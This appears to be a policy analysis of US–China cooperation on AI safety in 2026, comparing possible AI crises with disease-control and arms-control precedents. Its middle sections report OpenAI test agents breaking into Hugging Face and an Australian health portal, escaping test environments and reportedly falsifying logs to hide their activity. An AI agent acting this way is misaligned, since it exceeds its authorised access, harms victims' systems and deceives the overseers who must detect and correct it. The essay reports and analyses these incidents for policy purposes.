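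Disclosure is probably the hardest part, because a government can only warn of incidents it knows about. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. But companies have reasons to keep quiet, and Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (*Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026).

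A warning could also reveal what a model can do or where a computer system is weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. The receiving government might not believe even a full and prompt message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The September texts name nobody who could examine an AI incident for both sides, whereas American and Soviet officials could send disputed vaccine to laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada.

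### What happened in November

Officials were supposed to settle the channel's details around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent described his plans in a New York speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences.

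Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the summit went ahead. The dispute over chips had taken over the Geneva talks in 2024, but by 2026 the two governments were able to discuss AI safety even as that dispute was getting worse.

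Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI. But *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own account.

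Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the claim rests on Bessent's television interview. Xi's reported words about human control are consistent with it but do not mention military operations, and Bessent did not explain what he meant by "major".

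It is unclear whether the planned session of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November. A delay would not prove that the plan had failed. The Board of Trade, which the two countries also agreed on after the May summit, held its first meeting only on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

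### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University likewise doesn't expect summit diplomacy to change relations substantively. His caution is more convincing because he also called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year.

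Others see the agreement as something to build on. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a conversation about risks is the most realistic first step. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' agreements into practice. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

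Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to Abiri's proposal, so the talks could expand somewhat without a treaty. But comparing methods does not oblige anyone to use them. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. So McGuire is probably right about binding limits for now, though exchanges between specialists could still go further than they have.

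By late November 2026 the two countries were still mostly acting in parallel. Each government dealt with its own AI companies, and the Lima statement left each responsible for its own nuclear forces. Through the dialogue they also exchange some information, as the United States and Cuba did in their briefings during the Ebola epidemic. A working incident channel would count as coordination, because each side would watch for incidents at home and warn the other. Joint work would require something like a common procedure for testing AI agents, comparable to the vaccine manual that American and Soviet specialists wrote together.

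## Which of those conditions an AI crisis would meet

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but they had not yet had to handle one together. How they would behave depends a good deal on the kind of crisis. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The effect of an attack would depend on who was thought to be behind it. Criminals who threaten both countries give the two governments a common enemy, while an attack that one government blames on the other sets them against each other. A crisis could also develop without an incident if each government began to fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

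- Runaway agents: AI agents act outside their developer's control, for example by breaking into a hospital network in the other country.
- Misuse by a non-state group: criminals or terrorists use AI to attack banks or make a dangerous pathogen, without either government's support.
- Blamed attack: one government concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the other has used AI against it.
- Race: each government fears the other's lead and cuts back on safety to keep up.

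The table rates each crisis against the eight conditions, assuming that US–China relations are as they were in late November 2026. These ratings are less certain than those for the health cases because none of the four crises has yet happened between the two countries.

| Condition | Runaway agents | Misuse by a non-state group | Blamed attack | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | Partly | Partly | No | No |
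| Separate gains | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Shareable remedy | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Neutral body | No | Partly | No | No |
| Trusted experts | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Checkable facts | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Enough time | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stable relations | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Misuse of AI by a non-state group offers the best prospects for cooperation. It meets four of the conditions better than COVID-19 did and the rest equally well. A crisis caused by runaway agents has almost as good prospects, but it lacks a neutral body. An attack that one rival state blames on another meets four conditions less well than COVID-19 did and none better.

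Separate gains deserve the most attention because only this condition distinguished the successful health cases from the failures. Runaway agents meet it because the country they come from wants to avoid retaliation for something it did not order, and the country they enter wants to protect its systems. Companies in both countries build agents, so each government could be in either position. In a race, each side would gain if both took more care, but it might gain even more by taking the lead. President Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy article by the centre's head, Thomas Greminger. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan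 is right, talks could become harder just as China catches up and the race becomes more dangerous.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how blame and reporting work when AI agents get out of control. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards.

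OpenAI then searched its records for similar incidents and found that an agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | July | 19 June |
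| The victim notices | By 16 July, by itself | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | By 21 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

The Australian government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. So part of the delay occurred within a friendly government that had a working security team.

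Both victims, the Australian government and Hugging Face, could blame OpenAI for carelessness and still work with it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. But he did not accuse the United States of an attack. The head of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes how Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

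China would have much less reason to accept an innocent explanation. Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese health database in June. OpenAI would not have known for several weeks, and a Chinese security service that found traces of the intrusion would probably have suspected American intelligence. The suspicion could have grown if the agent had falsified logs to hide its activity, as VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents at Hugging Face did. One government could therefore blame another for an attack before anyone knew that runaway agents had caused it, so runaway agents only partly meet the "no blame" condition. How blame develops would depend on how quickly the developer comes forward and whether the other government believes it.

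According to the news site AsiaOne, Scott Bessent described on television an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. That understanding would not settle such a dispute, because outsiders can see that an intrusion has happened but cannot easily tell whether a person ordered it.

Misuse by a non-state group also scores "partly" on blame, because the group would probably use a model from an American or Chinese company. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that leading Chinese laboratories release their models for anyone to download. If terrorists used such a model, the United States could blame China for its release. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, so the dispute would be more like the one over COVID-19 than the one over fentanyl.

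### What companies know and governments do not

Governments collected most of the facts about smallpox, Ebola and COVID-19, even when they hid some of those facts. The Soviet government, for example, knew about the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk and chose not to report it. But the American government could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach in June or July, because OpenAI had not yet found it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

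OpenAI's search for further incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. As a result, the company notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. Both companies may be right, but an outsider has no practical way to repeat work on this scale, and the records contain commercially valuable details of unreleased models. In the smallpox campaign, a laboratory in Bilthoven could learn most of what it needed to know by testing a few samples of Soviet vaccine.

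A victim can check some of the facts. Australian security staff confirmed the weakness in the portal five days after OpenAI's email, but they could not confirm from their own systems what the agent had been asked to do, or why it did something else. OpenAI says that no patient records were accessed, but that claim rests largely on its own review, and the government is still investigating. The score for checkable facts is therefore "partly". For an attack blamed on a government, the score is "no", because the accused government would have to open its military or intelligence records to prove that it had not given the order.

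Kwon gave two reasons for the delay in September. The company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the Australians, and its staff treated the breach as a technical matter to be handled with their technical counterparts. Both reasons are consistent with good faith, and local officials in Wuhan might have given similar ones in December 2019. Kwon now thinks it is better to report even with only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

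This suggests that companies can report much faster once they decide to. But OpenAI changed its practice under heavy public pressure, and the change is voluntary. Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support. An American or Chinese company might be much less willing to give its government information that would then go to a rival state.

### Safety work that rivals could share

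American and Soviet scientists could share methods for making smallpox vaccine because better vaccine did not make either country's army stronger. Knowledge about AI safety is harder to share without strengthening a rival. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train models on people's judgments of which answers are better. The technique improves models' behavior but also makes them more useful, so a country that shared an improved version might help its rival build stronger systems.

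Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of safety work using four criteria:

1. Could the work advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere?
2. Could it help the rival's capabilities more than one's own?
3. Could it expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's networks?
4. Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software?

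| Area | Example | Main risk | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States could bend the standards to their own interests | Better |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | The rival could use them to build stronger systems, or tamper with them | Worse |
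| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Tests could reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

Protocols carry less risk than evaluations because they mostly record what everyone already knows. In an evaluation, testers try to find the most that a model can do, and their methods can make other models stronger. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some models. But the risk depends on what is tested. Two rivals could test how often models give false or biased answers without revealing anything about cyberweapons.

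Bucknall and colleagues considered only the risks of cooperation, so their ranking shows where it would be safest, not where it would do the most good. They based the ranking on argument and examples rather than a trial. None of the 22 researchers listed a Chinese institution, and the Chinese government might weigh the risks differently. Their reasoning is still useful for the current talks. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, reported by The Straits Times, is fairly safe, but testing each other's models would carry most of the risks the researchers describe. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be safer than either, and the incident channel needs one anyway.

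The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A reliable way to stop AI agents from copying themselves without approval could be worth sharing for the same reason. The shareable remedy therefore scores "partly" for runaway agents and for misuse, where the two countries could exchange warnings and some defences. It scores "no" for a race, because the remedy is to slow down, which each side would see as giving up an advantage.

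Specialists in the two countries already know each other fairly well. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Werbach also points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where leading scientists from both countries discuss extreme risks. But these specialists are mainly academics, who do not control companies' internal records and have no authority over military hackers. Henderson and Venediktov could settle a vaccine problem because each had his government's permission. No pair of American and Chinese AI specialists is known to have similar permission.

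### Verifying an agreement on AI

An agreement to limit dangerous training, or to keep certain systems under human control, would be of little use if neither side could check that the other was complying. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from investigating a system. An investigator might try to discover what data a company used to train a model, while a verifier would check the company's claim that it used a particular dataset. Verification can reveal less, because the parties can agree in advance exactly what to disclose.

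The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors measure the computing power in a data centre without seeing the models that run there. The inspectors might still notice the type of hardware and the security systems, so some researchers have proposed measuring devices that do not depend on the design of the chips.

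These methods were still at an early stage in 2025. Devices that measure computing power would have to resist physical tampering, or countries would need other safeguards such as spot checks on chip shipments. Mathematicians can prove that some software meets its specification, but Bucknall and colleagues consider such proofs badly underdeveloped for language models and for agents that deal with people. Methods for proving that an auditor reported a test result accurately could also help, and a country might want them for its own use.

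A rival that helped to design a verification system could hide a flaw in it and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, which would make cheating harder but would not protect secret components. Rivals can therefore cooperate more easily on research into verification than on verification itself, which would eventually have to reach the data centres and companies that both governments most want to protect. For now, a race does not meet the condition on checkable facts.

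### Possible counterparts to the WHO

No international body could do for AI what the WHO did for smallpox. The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as GCSP notes. UN advisers had recommended that such a panel publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks. A survey could help the two governments agree on the general danger but would be little help during an incident.

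Government AI safety institutes are closer to what a crisis would require, because they employ people who can test models. Several countries' institutes have formed an international network and run a pilot testing exercise together. Werbach reports that the Trump administration narrowed the US institute's work to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether a system does what its makers intend. Those are the two subjects most relevant to runaway agents, so the change matters less for that problem than for others. China established a counterpart in 2025. But each institute answers to its own government, so a rival would have little reason to accept its findings on a disputed attack.

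In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The United States eventually took part in smallpox eradication despite Soviet sponsorship, but that programme belonged to an organisation in which both countries were already members. A new body based in China would have to earn American trust from the start, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Werbach expects China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States turns away from them, while the organisations themselves may lose influence. This could repeat the problem of 2020, when the WHO still functioned but Trump no longer considered it neutral.

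Greminger supports a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on common definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The compact would be lighter than a regulator, but it would still need someone to run it, and neither rival has committed to it.

The lack of a neutral body matters less in some crises than in others. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the two governments could deal with it directly, just as the polio vaccine trials went ahead without an international organisation in charge. Misuse by a non-state group could involve many more countries, but police already cooperate through Interpol, and states recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime. According to Global Times, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation with the United States against drugs and online fraud had brought good results. These arrangements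 were not designed for AI, so misuse is rated only "partly" on the neutral-body condition.

### Warning time and the state of relations

Smallpox and Ebola outbreaks grew over weeks, but the agents that entered Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions in one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even with OpenAI's new practice of reporting within about 48 hours, a warning might come only after such an attack had ended.

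A late warning can still be useful, because the victim can fix the weakness and other organisations can check their own systems. Earlier warnings may also be possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been breaking out of their test environments for weeks, and that the company missed the signs or failed to act on them. People who could see the company's records therefore had more time to act than the speed of the attack suggests, but others did not.

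Misuse partly meets the time condition, because the speed of the harm depends on the weapon. A group that attacked banks could do damage in hours, while an engineered pathogen would spread at the pace of a disease. A blamed attack does not meet the condition, since leaders might have to decide whether to retaliate before technical staff had identified the source. A race can last for years, so slow negotiations could still help, though an agreement about today's systems might be out of date before it took effect.

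The score for relations is the one most easily changed. Relations score "yes" for runaway agents and misuse because they were not collapsing in November. They score "no" for a blamed attack because the accusation itself would damage them, much as the pandemic did in 2020. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem, The Straits Times reports. The remark was friendly, but it also suggests how much relations depend on two people. The two governments have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027.

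### Disease control or arms control

Greminger lists infectious disease, ozone depletion and nuclear proliferation among the threats against which hostile states have worked together. He argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. The long American delay over smallpox suggests it is not always enough.

The comparison between AI and disease is stronger when it is based on how the harm spreads. A runaway AI agent, like a virus, can cross a border without any government wanting it to. Safety may also depend on the least careful developer, who can endanger people in every country, including those whose own developers are careful. The response would resemble disease surveillance and containment. Technical teams would look for incidents early, isolate the affected systems and warn others who had been exposed,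 without first settling every political dispute. The smallpox campaign shows that rivals can cooperate on this kind of work while competing in almost everything else.

The main objection to the comparison with smallpox is that nobody was producing smallpox for profit, whereas the United States and China are building the systems that could cause an AI crisis and expect wealth and military strength from them. Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead. Werbach argues that AI that can find unknown weaknesses in software, or recruit spies through persuasion, is dangerous in an enemy's hands, but neither government is likely to give up its own, and eradication is not a possible goal as it was with smallpox.

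The Soviet Union valued smallpox as a weapon and still helped to end the disease, but it could keep its weapons laboratories separate from the vaccination campaign. A government would find it harder to cooperate on harmless uses of AI while hiding the rest, because the same model may write software for a business, test a hospital's defences and plan an attack.

For these reasons Werbach looks to Cold War arms control, in which each side had built the danger itself and both wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a misunderstanding. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, an opinion article, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed two major agreements on missiles in 1972, while the United States was still fighting Soviet-backed North Vietnam. That year the two superpowers also founded a joint research centre, the International Institute for Applied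 Systems Analysis. It did only non-secret research, so espionage never became a serious problem. The article proposes a similar institute for AI safety, arguing that most alignment research is already public.

The proposal is sensible for public research, but it leaves out a large part of the problem. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the most useful evidence about it was in the company's own records. Some safety methods also improve performance, so publishing them can be harmful.

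Arms control has its own weaknesses as a model. In the 1970s governments could count missile silos by satellite, but nobody can count copies of an AI model from space, and private companies own most of the leading models. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent than the missile treaties, because it covers materials with both peaceful and military uses. But without effective inspections, it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

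Arms control is the better comparison for an AI race or an attack that one government blames on the other, because each government fears what the other intends. Disease control fits misuse by a non-state group better, and it also fits runaway AI agents as long as both governments believe the event was an accident. Sharing nuclear safety devices falls between the two, since it reduced the risk of an accident without limiting either side's weapons. A similar approach may suit runaway agents, because the United States and China could exchange warnings and safety methods for several years before either was ready to accept limits on what it builds.
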